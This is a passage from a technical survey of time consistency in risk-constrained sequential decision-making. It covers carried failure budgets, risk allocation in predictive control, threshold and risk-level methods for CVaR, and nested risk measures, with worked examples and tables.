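The two formulations are equivalent. Suppose the final condition, g(x_T) ≤ z_T, holds in every run. The expected value of z_T is its starting value δ, so the expected value of g(x_T), which is the failure probability, is at most δ. Conversely, take any plan whose failure probability P(F) is at most δ. At each step, let D be the change in the probability of failure given what the agent has observed so far. Adding these changes to δ gives z_T = δ − P(F) + g(x_T), which is at least g(x_T) because P(F) ≤ δ.

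With the final condition in this form, dynamic programming applies again. Let L be the cost of a step, K the final cost, w the next disturbance and f(x, u, w) the next state. The Bellman equation is

V_T(x, z) = K(x) if g(x) ≤ z, and infinity otherwise;

V_t(x, z) = min over u and D, with E[D] = 0, of E[ L(x, u, w) + V_{t+1}(f(x, u, w), z + D) ].

The earlier update rule is a special case. When an agent with z = 0.10 faces an immediate failure risk of 0.04, z must rise to 1 in the branches where the agent fails. To keep the average at 0.10, z must fall to 0.0625 in the other branches, since 0.04 × 1 + 0.96 × 0.0625 = 0.10. The fall in the surviving branches only offsets the rise in the failed ones, so z does not tend to fall on average.

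In the new equation, the risk limit still links the branches, but only one step at a time, through the condition that D averages to zero. Carpentier and colleagues remark that z "seems to be the minimal information" that one has to add, but they do not prove it.

The equation also shows that the augmented problem meets Shapiro's proposed condition that optimality at a state should not depend on states that can no longer occur. Once the agent knows x and z, V_t(x, z) depends only on what can still happen. But the plan that set z weighed this branch against the others, so z still reflects those other branches, which will not satisfy someone who thinks they have become irrelevant.

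### The dam experiment

Carpentier and colleagues tested the method on a small simulated dam. It starts with 10 units of water, holds at most 20, and runs for 12 periods. In each period the operator can release up to 3 units through a turbine, and a random inflow of 0 to 4 units arrives. Electricity sells for 10 per unit in the first three periods, falls to 4 in the middle and returns to 10 in the last. The operator maximises expected revenue, but the dam must hold at least 10 units at the end with probability 0.9. Ending below that level counts as failure, so the risk budget is 0.10.

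Carpentier and colleagues solved the problem with two methods. The first method replaces the constraint with a bonus λ, the multiplier, for ending at or above the required level. After about ten adjustments, they found that λ = 62.405 gives the required probability. The resulting policy depends only on the date and the water level. The second method uses the augmented equation, and its policy also depends on z. They then simulated both policies over 10,000 inflow sequences, once from the beginning and once from period 3 with only 5 units in the dam.

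| Policy | Starting point | Probability of reaching the level | Average revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed multiplier | Period 0, 10 units | 0.903 | 188.94 |
| Augmented | Period 0, 10 units, requirement 0.9 | 0.896 | 187.47 |
| Fixed multiplier | Period 3, 5 units | 0.833 | 92.04 |
| Augmented | Period 3, 5 units, requirement 0.9 | 0.902 | 87.71 |

The two policies do almost equally well when started from the beginning. With 10,000 runs, estimates of a true probability of 0.9 typically vary by about 0.003, so 0.903 and 0.896 are both compatible with it. The gap between 0.833 and 0.902 from the later start is far too large to be due to chance.

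Carpentier and colleagues take this gap to show that the fixed-multiplier policy is not time-consistent. That is correct under their definition, which requires a single policy to be optimal for every starting state and constraint level. The augmented policy meets this definition, since the operator computes it once and can then apply it to any water level and constraint level. The fixed multiplier is right for only one starting point and one constraint level, so the operator cannot use it to require 0.9 from a different starting point.

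In the last row, Carpentier and colleagues set the requirement to 0.9 by hand, so the comparison does not show that the original plan, carried forward, would deliver 0.9 from that state. Setting it by hand is a budget reset, which the augmented policy carries out well. The original plan requires 0.9 on average over all the water levels possible at period 3, and 5 units is lower than most of them. Such a level is not unusual. The dam reaches it if the operator releases the maximum in the first three periods and the total inflow is 4 units instead of the expected 6 (10 − 9 + 4 = 5).

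Since the fixed-multiplier policy is an optimal plan from the start, the probability it achieves at that point is close to what the plan had allotted there. The carried requirement would therefore be about 0.833, not 0.9. An augmented policy that started with 0.833 should behave much like the fixed multiplier and earn about 92. The published runs do not include this test, which would directly check consistency in the sense of keeping to the original plan. Demanding more safety at period 3 than the plan had allotted to that state lowers revenue by about 4.3, the difference between the last two rows.

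In some simulated paths, the inflow is so low that the optimal policy is to abandon the final level and sell as much water as possible. The remaining failure budget has then risen to 1. Carpentier and colleagues consider this normal for a problem with a probability constraint. The pattern is the same as for the winner who squanders, except that bad luck triggers it here.

### Planners that start again at every step

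Solving such an equation in full usually takes too long to control a vehicle or industrial plant in real time, so controllers often use model predictive control and replan at every step. They must spread the limit on failure probability over the steps of each plan and set how much of it carries over to the next plan.

A common way to spread the risk is risk allocation, which Ono and Williams introduced in 2008. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) explains that the planner replaces the single limit on the whole plan's probability of failure with a separate limit δ_i on the probability of violating each constraint, such as staying clear of a wall at step i. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities, so a plan that meets the separate limits also meets the total limit, provided the separate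 limits add up to no more than the total. The planner can then allow more risk where it improves the plan most.

Splitting a total failure probability of 0.03 evenly over 30 steps allows 0.001 per step. A robot crossing open ground does not need that much, while a robot squeezing through a gap could use much more. Iterative risk allocation solves the problem with fixed shares, moves unused risk to the constraints that limited the plan, and solves it again. *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2020) compares even and iterative allocation on a problem with a limit of 0.03. The true failure probability came very close to the limit with iterative allocation but fell far below it with even shares, so the even-share plan was more cautious than the limit required.

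The drawback is repeated optimisation. *Stochastic Data-Driven Predictive Control with Equivalence to Stochastic MPC* (2023) notes that each round is a quadratic problem, which computers solve efficiently, but the controller has to repeat it until the objective value stops changing. *Chance Constrained Motion Planning for High-Dimensional Robots* (2018) describes a variant that moves spare risk to violated constraints first, to reach an acceptable plan in fewer rounds.

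Risk allocation divides the limit among steps but not among branches, so the planner fixes each step's share in advance, whatever the agent will have seen by then. It also leaves open how to set the limit when the agent replans. *Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) shows that setting it in proportion to the plan's length can let the total risk far exceed the original limit. Suppose a vehicle may collide with probability at most α over T steps, and each plan covers N steps with a limit of αN/T. Each plan may put its entire allowance into its first step, which is the only one the vehicle carries out before replanning. Over the whole journey, the allowances can then add up to αN. With α = 0.01, a journey of 1,000 steps and plans of 20 steps, each plan may risk only 0.0002, but the total can reach 0.2.

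Their own algorithm keeps an account. It plans within the current budget, carries out the first action, and subtracts the risk of that action before planning again. Whatever the vehicle has not spent stays available. The charge for each step includes the risk of an emergency stop immediately afterwards, so the vehicle can always afford to brake if it later finds no plan within its budget. (Huang and colleagues count a stationary vehicle as safe even if another one runs into it.)

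This accounting is cautious because it uses plain subtraction and deducts risk for emergency stops that mostly never happen. It also leaves the same remaining budget whatever the vehicle observes after the step, so it does not move budget towards the situations where risk would be most useful. However, the budget takes little computation to update. Huang and colleagues report that their planner was both safer and less conservative than the alternatives in two simulated driving tasks, and they also ran it on an autonomous heavy truck.

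Wang and Gros object to any splitting of the limit by step. If equal limits on N separate steps are to guarantee that a whole mission survives with probability S, each step must be safe with probability at least (N − 1 + S)/N. For S = 0.9 and 100 steps this is 0.999, and it approaches 1 as the mission gets longer. Adding up the per-step failure probabilities also counts related failures separately. A car that strays over a boundary and stays there for five steps is counted as failing five times, although the mission fails only once. Wang and Gros consider risk allocation an improvement on equal limits, but they find it still conservative for this reason and say it requires a lot of computation.

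The controller can use the previous plan to set the minimum safety probability for the new one. At each step k, it computes the probability that the previous plan would keep the system safe for the rest of the mission, starting from the state actually reached. The new plan must achieve at least γ_k times that probability, where the designer chooses γ_k between 0 and 1. If the first plan is safe with probability S_0, the mission succeeds with probability at least S_0 times the product of all the γ_k.

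If the factors are all 1, the new plan is at least as safe from each state as the one it replaces, so the average safety over states cannot fall. A factor of 0.99 lets it fall by at most one per cent at that step. The controller also always has an acceptable plan, because it can keep the old one.

The factors determine how much of a plan's unused risk budget later plans can use. In the damaged-agent example, the original plan gives the agent a survival probability of 0.975, although the limit requires only 0.90. With a factor of 1, a new plan after a smooth start must be completely safe because the original plan was completely safe in that branch, so the spare 0.075 cannot be used. With a factor of 0.90/0.975, the new plan needs a survival probability of only about 0.923 after a smooth start and 0.46 after damage. These requirements average exactly 0.90 when weighted by the probabilities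 of the two branches. A controller that replans many times must divide this reduction among its factors, and the designer must decide whether to release the spare risk early or late.

A controller of this kind may still switch to a better plan, but unlike an agent that resets its budget, it always stays within the overall limit.

### Costs in computation and memory

Adding z to the state increases the computation for the dam. Without z, the program chooses among 11 possible releases at each of 201 water levels. With z, it works on a two-dimensional grid of water levels and z values, and at every point it also chooses how z will change for each of the 21 possible inflows. Each further limit adds another dimension. If 100 values represent a budget accurately enough, one limit makes the table 100 times larger and three limits make it a million times larger.

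Wang and Gros's rule avoids the table, but at every step the controller has to evaluate the old plan's safety over the whole remaining mission. They do this with sampled scenarios for systems with linear dynamics. When failure is rare, sampling requires many simulated runs. Estimating a failure probability of 0.001 to within about a tenth of its value by simple counting takes on the order of 100,000. Wang and Gros's plans also extend to the end of the mission, and they leave plans with a shorter, moving horizon to future work. If the agent cannot fully observe its state, Huang and colleagues note that the exact problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves large cases in reasonable time.

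All these methods track the remaining failure probability using modelled risks, since nobody can observe a risk that did not materialise. Suppose the agent starts with an allowed failure probability of 0.10 and records a step's risk as 0.04 when it was really 0.08. After surviving the step, it calculates that 0.0625 remains, but the correct figure is 0.02/0.92, or about 0.022. If it then takes a further risk of 0.0625, its failure probability from the start is about 0.14. Surviving the step gives little evidence of the mistake, because the agent would probably have survived at either level of risk.

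During the episode, the agent needs to store only one number per limit, the remaining failure probability, but it cannot reconstruct that number from its surroundings. A replacement controller that takes over a damaged machine can inspect the damage, the date and the position, but it cannot tell from these whether the original plan allowed a failure probability of 0.5 in this situation or zero. The remaining failure probability therefore has to be saved with the rest of the agent's records and kept through every restart and handover.

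## Carrying a threshold or a risk level for CVaR

An agent with a limit on its probability of failure can keep to its plan by storing the failure probability it has left. With a CVaR criterion on the return, what the agent should store is less obvious, because whether an outcome belongs to the worst fraction α depends on the returns in every branch, including those the agent never enters. A return of 5 may be in the tail under one plan and above it under another.

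Researchers have proposed that the agent carry either a threshold, which is the return it still needs in order to stay out of the tail, or a risk level, which is the size of the tail that applies from its current state on. Either can describe a plan the agent already has, but only the threshold reliably leads to the best plan. The flaw in the risk-level method went unnoticed until 2023.

### A threshold fixed at the start

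R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev published the general formula for CVaR in 2000. It maximises b − (1/α) · E[max(b − R, 0)] over the threshold b. The term max(b − R, 0) is the shortfall, the amount by which the return misses b. Raising b by one small unit adds a unit to the first term, but it also increases the shortfall in every outcome below b, which subtracts P(R < b)/α units. Raising b therefore increases the expression until the outcomes below b have a total probability of α, so the best b is the edge of the bad tail. In the four-outcome example with α = 0.10, the best threshold is 0. The only shortfall is then 200 with probability 0.05, and the formula gives 0 − 10/0.10 = −100, as before. A threshold of 40 would give −140.

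To find the policy with the highest CVaR, the agent has to maximise over both policies and thresholds, and it may do so in either order. In 2011, Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott built a solution method on this fact. It puts the choice of threshold on the outside:

max over π of CVaR_α(R) = max over b of { b − (1/α) · min over π of E[max(b − R, 0)] }.

For a fixed b, the inner problem is to minimise the expected shortfall. Zhao, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Efficient CVaR RL in Low-rank MDPs*, set out the construction in terms of rewards. The agent starts with b, subtracts each reward r as it arrives, and treats the result as part of its state. If W_t(x, b) is the lowest expected shortfall from state x at time t with threshold b, then

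W_T(x, b) = max(b, 0);

W_t(x, b) = min over u of E[ W_{t+1}(x′, b − r) ].

If an agent with a threshold of 10 earns 6, its threshold falls to 4. If it next earns 7, the threshold falls to −3, and the agent can lose 3 before it has any shortfall.

The inner problem is an ordinary expected-cost problem on the augmented state (x, b), so the principle of optimality applies, and a plan that is optimal for a given starting b remains optimal at every later state. The branches affect one another only through the starting threshold.

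The inconsistency returns if the agent chooses a new threshold partway through. In Gagne and Dayan's two-stage example, where the agent planned to gamble at B and then refused, a threshold of 1 is optimal at the start. If the agent keeps this threshold at B, the gamble has an expected shortfall of 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 and the certain 0 has a shortfall of 1, so it gambles as planned. If it maximises the formula again at B with α = 0.1, the best threshold is 0. The gamble then has an expected shortfall of 0.2 and the certain 0 has none, so the agent refuses the gamble.

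A threshold is easier to keep track of than a remaining failure probability. A replacement controller can work it out from the starting value and the rewards so far, for example from an account balance. The agent updates the threshold by subtracting the rewards it actually received, so errors in its risk model do not build up in the threshold, although they can still lead to a poor starting value.

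The size of the threshold determines how cautious the agent is. If no available continuation can exceed the threshold, the shortfall is b − R, and the agent maximises its expected return without regard to risk, as it does at B. If every continuation is sure to exceed the threshold, the shortfall is always zero, and the agent has no reason to prefer a certain gain of 50 to a certain gain of 2. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) note in *Decoupling Time and Risk* that an agent with a pure CVaR criterion can become indifferent in this way once it has accumulated enough. This happens because CVaR ignores everything above the tail, so a designer who cares about those gains has to add a term for the average return.

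The agent also has to search for the best starting threshold, b. For a single policy, the formula is concave in b and has one peak, but the best policy changes with b, and the maximum of several concave curves can have several peaks. Moghimi and colleagues search over a grid of starting thresholds and bound the resulting loss. For CVaR, a grid with spacing s contributes at most (1 + 1/α)·s/2 to this loss. With α = 0.05, that is 10.5 times the spacing, and a smaller α requires a finer grid to keep the same bound.

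### Minimising the chance of missing a target

In *Time Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures*, Boda and Filar (2006) gave an example in which CVaR is not time-consistent and proposed that investors planning over several periods use a target-percentile measure instead. With such a measure, the investor fixes a target for the total return and judges a plan by the probability of missing it.

The recursion for W also solves this problem if the final cost is 1 when b is above zero and 0 otherwise. The plan stays optimal because the target does not change, and the same would be true if the final cost were any other function of the final threshold.

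The choice of function does affect what the agent does when it is behind its target. Suppose it still needs 5 and can take either a certain 4 or a gamble that returns 5 with probability 0.1 and −100 otherwise. An agent that minimises the probability of missing the target takes the gamble, because the certain 4 always misses. An agent that minimises the expected shortfall below the target takes the 4, because its shortfall is 1 and the gamble's expected shortfall is 94.5. Boda and Filar later based multi-stage versions of CVaR and of value-at-risk, the return at the edge of the tail, on the target-percentile measure.

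### Learning a policy with a threshold

The recursion requires the agent to know the probabilities. In reinforcement learning, the agent has to discover good actions by trial and error, and the threshold method gives it little to learn from because the augmented problem penalizes only the final shortfall. Every step before the end has a reward of zero, even if the original task gives a reward at each step.

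The difficulty is worse in tasks without a fixed end. Such tasks usually discount later rewards by a factor γ per step, and the threshold update becomes (b − r)/γ, which restates the remaining requirement in the next step's units. Muni, Taboga and colleagues show in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* that the Bellman equation then has no reward term, so a function that is zero everywhere satisfies it, and no other bounded function does. An algorithm that starts from a bounded guess can therefore converge to zero and learn nothing about risk. The correct solution is unbounded because the shortfall grows without limit as the threshold rises.

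Their remedy is to pay the agent at each step for reducing its shortfall. In the notation used here, the new reward is

max(b, 0) − max(b − r, 0).

Suppose the agent starts with a threshold of 10 and earns 6, then 7, then loses 5. Its threshold goes from 10 to 4, then −3, then 2. Without discounting, the new rewards are 6, 4 and −2, which add up to 8, the initial 10 less the final shortfall of 2. The intermediate terms cancel in the same way for any sequence of rewards. Since the initial 10 is the same for every policy, a policy with a higher expected total of new rewards has a lower expected shortfall.

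With these rewards, the correct solution is bounded, and Muni and colleagues prove that repeated Bellman updates converge to it from any bounded starting guess. They also give a version of Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action from experience. After each real transition, the algorithm can update its estimates for every threshold on a grid, because it can compute how each threshold would have changed. The designer can then look up the best starting threshold for any α without retraining. If the grid has spacing s, the loss in CVaR is at most γs/((1 − γ)α). With γ = 0.9, α = 0.1 and s = 0.01, the bound is 0.9.

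In tests of the method, a simulated robot lost 1 point for each move and 10 for entering a crater. As α decreased, the robot took longer routes and entered fewer craters. Q-learning closely matched the solution computed from known probabilities, except for α between about 0.5 and 0.6, where the best route changes. The experiments cover only problems small enough to store in a table, so they do not show how the method works with neural networks.

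Policy-gradient methods adjust a policy in the direction that improves its CVaR, and a simple version learns only from the worst fraction α of episodes. Muni and colleagues point out that these methods use data inefficiently and can suffer from "blindness to success", in which the agent ignores good strategies because their results lie above the tail. Most also search only among policies that take only the current state as input, and the best policy for CVaR may not be one of these.

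Zhao and colleagues address tasks with too many states to list. They assume that the transition probabilities have a hidden structure of low dimension d, which the agent must learn. Their algorithm alternates between collecting episodes, fitting a model, and planning with a bonus for situations it has rarely tried, and each plan includes a starting threshold. The number of episodes sufficient to come within ε of the best CVaR grows, apart from logarithmic factors, as

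H^7 · A^2 · d^4 / (α^2 · ε^2),

where H is the length of an episode and A the number of actions. The number of states does not appear, which is the main achievement. Halving α multiplies the bound by 4, and doubling the length of the episode multiplies it by 128. This is an upper bound, so an agent may need far fewer episodes in practice.

### Other discount rates and human feedback

Discounting can make an agent inconsistent even without a risk criterion. With hyperbolic discounting, a reward t days away has a weight of 1/(1 + kt). For k = 1, a person prefers $1 today to $1.10 tomorrow, but prefers $1.10 in 366 days to $1 in 365. Restarting the count on day 365 reverses the second preference, so it has much the same effect as resetting the risk budget.

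Moghimi and colleagues deal with both problems by carrying the date and a "stock", which is the threshold with its sign reversed. Each update divides by the ratio of the next day's weight to the present day's weight instead of by a constant γ. They prove that, if the horizon is finite and known, solving the problem backwards gives an optimal plan for a broad family of risk measures that includes CVaR. Their largest experiment, on 50 Atari games, tests discounting, not CVaR. In 39 of the games, an agent that kept the original clock did better than one that restarted it. The median improvement was about 18 per cent, with three training runs per game.

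An agent must know its rewards to track either the threshold or the stock. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, it has to infer them from people's comparisons of episodes. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, study this problem when an adversary can reverse up to C of the comparisons. Their agent compares each episode with a fixed reference episode, estimates the rewards, and subtracts the estimates from its threshold. Errors in the estimates therefore make the threshold wrong too, which cannot happen when the agent observes its rewards.

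The algorithm gives less weight to comparisons in directions where its estimates are still poor, since a false answer could do most harm there. Ni and Lai bound the regret, the total CVaR lost over K episodes compared with always using the best policy. If the transition probabilities are known, the main terms are

(d/κ) · √(K/α) + d · C/(κ · α),

where d is the number of reward features and κ measures how strongly people's answers respond to differences in reward. Reducing α from 0.2 to 0.05 doubles the first term, which reflects ordinary uncertainty, and quadruples the second, which reflects the false answers.

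CVaR is more sensitive to errors when α is small, because its dual formula can multiply the probability of a bad outcome by up to 1/α. Ni and Lai illustrate this with a return that is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise. If p is at most α, the return's CVaR is 1 − p/α, so when α is 0.1, an error of 0.01 in p changes the CVaR by 0.1.

The simulations used a two-step task with nine initial choices, α = 0.2 and 20 reversed answers over 6,000 episodes. Average regret was between about 2,600 and 2,700 under four kinds of attack, roughly half that of the same method without the weighting. A version that ignored the possibility of false answers sometimes had even lower regret, but with 80 reversed answers its range of plausible rewards excluded the true ones in all ten trials. The theory also assumes that the agent can solve each planning problem exactly, which is realistic only for small tasks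 like this one.

### A risk level that changes with luck

The second method starts from the dual formula, in which CVaR is the lowest expected return that limited reweighting can produce. Georg Pflug and Alois Pichler showed how to apply this reweighting one step at a time. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, turned their result into a planning algorithm. For a fixed policy, and with rewards in place of the costs that Chow and colleagues use,

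CVaR_y(R, from x) = min over m of { sum over x′ of P(x′) · m(x′) · CVaR_{y·m(x′)}(R, from x′) }.

Here y is the current risk level and R is the total return. Each multiplier m(x′) lies between 0 and 1/y, and the multipliers average to 1. After a move to x′, the new level is y · m(x′). Bad luck usually raises the level and good luck lowers it.

The risk level is 0.1 at the start of the two-stage example. The move to B has a multiplier of 10, which raises the level to 1.0, so the agent should compare its options at B by their averages, as the original plan did. The other branch has a multiplier of 0 because none of its outcomes are in the tail.

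When the agent follows a fixed plan, the level is the probability, given what has happened so far, that the episode will end in the worst fraction α of outcomes. An outcome that straddles the edge of this tail counts in part. The level begins at α and, if no outcome straddles the edge, ends at 1 or 0. Because the multipliers average to 1, the expected next level equals the present one. The level therefore behaves just like the variable z that Carpentier and colleagues introduced for limits on an expectation.

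Chow and colleagues also interpret CVaR as protection against errors in the model. An adversary may multiply the transition probabilities at each step, but the product of its multipliers along any path must not exceed 1/α, so it cannot make the worst happen at every step. The lowest expected return it can cause is the CVaR. With α = 0.1, an adversary that has made one bad transition five times as likely can at most double the probability of the next.

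To find a policy, Chow and colleagues computed the best value for each state and risk level and chose the action that achieved it. The method was attractive because risk levels always lie between 0 and 1, so a planner can use the same grid for any task, and because one table seemed to give the optimal policy for every starting α. Many later papers built on the algorithm.

### Why optimising by risk level fails

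In 2023, Jia Lin Hau, Erick Delage and colleagues gave counterexamples in which this algorithm returns a suboptimal policy. Mathieu Godbout and Audrey Durand explain the cause in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*. The formula is correct for a policy that does not depend on the multipliers, but the algorithm allows the policy to depend on the level, which depends on the multipliers. In effect, the adversary chooses first and the agent responds. In the actual problem, the agent commits to a policy first, and the CVaR is the worst that the adversary can do to that policy.

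A small example with α = 0.5 shows the effect. With probability 0.5 the episode ends with a return of 16. Otherwise the agent reaches a state s and chooses one of three actions.

| Action at s | Returns | CVaR at s, level 0.75 | CVaR from the start, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 10 for certain | 10 | 10 |
| Mixed | 9 with probability 0.75, 20 with probability 0.25 | 9 | 10.75 |
| Gamble | 0 or 30 with equal probability | 10 | 8 |

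The mixed action is best, but the algorithm finds a level of 0.75 at s. At that level, the safe action and the gamble are tied and the mixed action is worse, so the algorithm returns one of the tied actions. It also reports a value of 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 16 = 11.5, which no policy can achieve.

The adversary could hold the safe action to 10 by raising the level at s to 1, but in the algorithm's calculation the agent would then switch to the gamble, whose average is 15. The adversary could hold the gamble to 8 with a level of 0.5, but the agent would then switch to the safe action and get an average of 13. The level of 0.75 is the adversary's best compromise against an agent that can switch. An actual agent can't switch in this way, because the multipliers exist only in the calculation.

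Godbout and Durand prove that the value computed using risk levels is never below the true CVaR of the resulting policy. The two are equal if one can assign a level to every history so that the levels match the true tail, average correctly at each step, and lead the policy to the actions it actually took. If these conditions conflict, the computed value is too high. They never conflict for a policy that ignores the level, so the computed value is always correct for such a policy.

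The error also affects an agent that already has the best plan. If the agent in the example plans to take the mixed action and reaches s, its level is correctly 0.75, since the return of 9 is in the tail and the return of 20 is not. But if it then maximizes CVaR at that level, it abandons the plan, because the safe action gives 10 and the mixed action gives 9. Switching to the safe action lowers the CVaR measured at the start from 10.75 to 10, so the plan is still not time-consistent even though the agent carried the level forward.

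This happens because maximising CVaR at s includes choosing a new threshold. The risk level specifies how much of the tail lies in this branch, but not where the tail ends. Under the original plan, the tail ends at 16, a value that comes from the other branch. With a threshold of 16, the expected shortfall at s is 6 for the safe action, 5.25 for the mixed action and 8 for the gamble, so an agent that carries the threshold keeps to the mixed action.

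### One risk level, three different actions

Godbout and Durand show that no algorithm can guarantee a single policy that is optimal for every α, although a better algorithm might avoid the error for one value of α. They use an example from Hau and colleagues in which the process moves with equal probability to s1 or s2. The agent has a choice only at s1, among actions a1, a2 and a3. Action a2 gives the highest CVaR for α below 0.375, a3 between 0.375 and 0.6875, and a1 above 0.6875.

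For three starting values of α, they compute the best plan's level when the agent reaches s1. The levels at s2 follow because, for each α, the levels at s1 and s2 must average to α.

| Starting α | Best action at s1 | Level at s1 | Level at s2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | a2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.50 | a3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | a1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The agent arrives at s1 with a level of 0.5 in all three cases but needs a different action in each. A policy that depends only on the state and the level must take the same action in each case, so it is wrong in at least two of the three. Godbout and Durand find overlapping requirements, and therefore the same conflict, over a wide range of α.

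They conclude that designers should compute a policy for one chosen α at a time. They leave open whether risk levels can always represent the best plan for a single α without an error in its computed value. They still see a practical advantage in risk levels, because the threshold method must track accumulated rewards that may be unbounded.

Muni and colleagues' results weaken that argument. They show that with discounting and bounded rewards, a planner can confine the threshold to a fixed interval without losing optimality. Their table also works for every α, the benefit that Chow and colleagues claimed for risk levels. In the three-action example, the agent would reach s1 with a different threshold for each α, so the same table could give a2, a3 and a1.

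## Measuring risk recursively at every step

An agent that carries a threshold can keep to its CVaR plan, but the threshold may depend on outcomes that can no longer occur, as the threshold of 16 did for the agent that planned to take the mixed action. Shapiro and Pichler object to the threshold method for this reason. People who share this objection blame the risk measure and think the designer should replace it with one whose assessments at different times don't contradict each other.

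### Acceptable tomorrow but not today

The following example, adapted from Chow and Pavone, uses their tail of α = 2/3 and their requirement that the CVaR be at least 0. The process enters one of two equally likely branches, each with three equally likely returns, and the agent has no choices to make.

| Time of assessment | Possible returns | CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| In the first branch | −10, 12, 12 | 1 |
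| In the second branch | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| At the start | −10, 0, 0, 0, 12, 12 | −2.5 |

In the first branch, the worst two-thirds of outcomes are −10 and one of the 12s, which average 1. At the start, the worst two-thirds are −10 and the three zeros, which average −2.5. The agent therefore rejects a prospect at the start that it is sure to find acceptable at the next stage.

This can cost the agent money. If it owns the prospect, it would pay 2 today to be rid of it, because a certain −2 is better than −2.5. Tomorrow, in either branch, it would be willing to take the prospect back for nothing, which would return it to its original position but 2 poorer. An agent that foresaw this could refuse to pay, but only by disregarding its own risk measure.

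Chow and Pavone call such behaviour irrational and say that other risk measures applied once from the start produce similar paradoxes. Iancu, Petrik and Subramanian, in *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures*, give an example of the opposite contradiction. A process moves up or down twice, and the agent pays 100 if the two moves differ. The probability of moving up is either 0.4 at every step or 0.6 at every step, and the agent assumes whichever gives the higher expected cost. At the start, both probabilities give an expected cost of 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 100 = 48, so the agent prefers this risk to a certain cost of 50. After either first move, the higher expected cost is 60, so the agent would rather pay the 50.

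CVaR fails even a weaker test than the earlier definition of consistent evaluations. *A survey of time consistency of dynamic risk measures* (Bielecki, Cialenco and Pitera, 2016) includes weaker notions that concern only whether the agent accepts or rejects a risk. In the α = 2/3 example, CVaR fails the test for acceptance because the agent accepts the prospect in every state tomorrow but rejects it today.

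### Building the measure backwards

A nested risk measure avoids the contradiction by construction. The agent assesses the last step first and replaces each state with the resulting number. It then applies the one-step measure to those numbers at the step before, and so on back to the start. Andrzej Ruszczyński developed this approach for Markov decision processes in 2010. With CVaR as the one-step measure, a policy has the value

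r_0 + CVaR_α( r_1 + CVaR_α( r_2 + … ) ),

where each CVaR covers only the uncertainty about the next state. The static criterion would be CVaR_α(r_0 + r_1 + r_2 + …), which applies the measure once to the total. To find the best policy, the agent solves

V_t(x) = max over u of { r(x, u) + CVaR_α( V_{t+1}(x′) ) },

working backwards from the last stage.

In the α = 2/3 example, the two branches have values of 1 and 0. At the start, the worst two-thirds of the probability consists of 0 with probability 1/2 and 1 with probability 1/6, so the nested CVaR is (1/6)/(2/3) = 0.25. The static CVaR there was −2.5, so the nested measure is less strict at the start, and the agent now accepts the prospect at both times.

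The recursion satisfies Bellman's principle because it has two properties. The later part of a plan affects today's value only through the values V_{t+1} of the next states, and the one-step measure is monotone, so raising one of those values never lowers today's value. An agent that finds a better continuation in one branch can therefore adopt it without making the whole plan worse. Expected return has the same two properties. Shapiro and Pichler prove that a policy is optimal and time-consistent if and only if it solves the backward equations.

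The agent does not need to remember a risk budget, threshold or risk level, because the one-step measure uses only the current state, the action and the probabilities of the next states. It still chooses a new threshold at every state, since each one-step CVaR is a maximum over thresholds. Under the static criterion, choosing a new threshold made the agent abandon its plan, but a nested plan already accounts for the later thresholds.

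The guarantee does not cover every optimal plan. CVaR ignores improvements outside the tail, so a plan can be optimal even if it contains a needlessly bad continuation. Shapiro and Ugurlu (2016), in *Decomposability and time consistency of risk averse multistage programs*, gave the earlier example in which the agent pays z in one branch and 4z in the other, with z between 1 and 2. That example used the worst case, but nested CVaR also has inconsistent optimal plans in the same setting. If the branches are equally likely and α = 0.5, the tail is the second branch alone, so planning to pay 2 instead of 1 in the first branch does not raise the CVaR at the start.

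A designer can rule out such plans by solving backwards or by giving the expected value some weight at each step, for example by using 0.1 times the expectation plus 0.9 times CVaR. Paying 2 in the first branch then lowers the value at the start by 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so the agent is no longer indifferent.

Shapiro and Pichler interpret a nested measure as a series of insurance premiums. At each stage the agent buys cover for the next period only, at a price that depends on what has happened so far, and today's risk includes the cost of insuring against high premiums later. This interpretation fits a firm that has to renew its cover every year well. It fits less well when only the final outcome matters, as it does for a saver concerned with the value of a pension at retirement.

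### The uniqueness theorem

Nested CVaR is a different measure from CVaR, and a designer might hope to find a measure that is consistent without nesting. If the measure may depend only on the distribution of the outcome, the only candidates are, as already noted, the entropic measures (1/γ) · log E[exp(γX)] and their limits, the expectation and the worst case. The theorem assumes that the measure ρ is convex and monotone, and that adding a certain amount to every outcome adds the same amount to the risk. Consistency then requires that

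ρ(ρ(X, given what is known later)) = ρ(X).

Under certain regularity conditions, no other measure of this kind satisfies the equation. Shapiro and Pichler credit the result to Kupper and Schachermayer (2009). *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions* states it for measures that are also "relevant", which roughly means that they assign some risk to any loss with positive probability.

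If ρ must also be coherent, only the two limits remain, the expectation and the worst case, because coherence requires that doubling every outcome doubles the risk. Shapiro reaches a related conclusion for finite scenario trees in *Time consistency of dynamic risk measures* (2012). When coherent one-step measures that each depend only on the distribution are composed, the result depends only on the distribution of the final outcome if it is the expectation or the worst case, and not otherwise.

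Kupper and Schachermayer also drop the condition about adding a certain amount. They show that, under two further technical conditions, the consistent measures among those that are strictly monotone, continuous and dependent only on the distribution are those of the form u⁻¹(E[u(X)]), where u is a continuous, strictly increasing function. This is the certain amount that an agent with utility function u would value as much as the gamble X. An agent that cares only about the distribution of its total return and wants consistent assessments therefore has to maximise some expected utility, and no such utility function reproduces CVaR.

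The table shows that the designer has to give something up. The CVaR row assumes that the agent applies CVaR afresh at each date, with α strictly between 0 and 1.

| Measure | Depends only on the distribution of outcomes | Scales with the stakes | Consistent assessments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Worst case | Yes | Yes | Yes |
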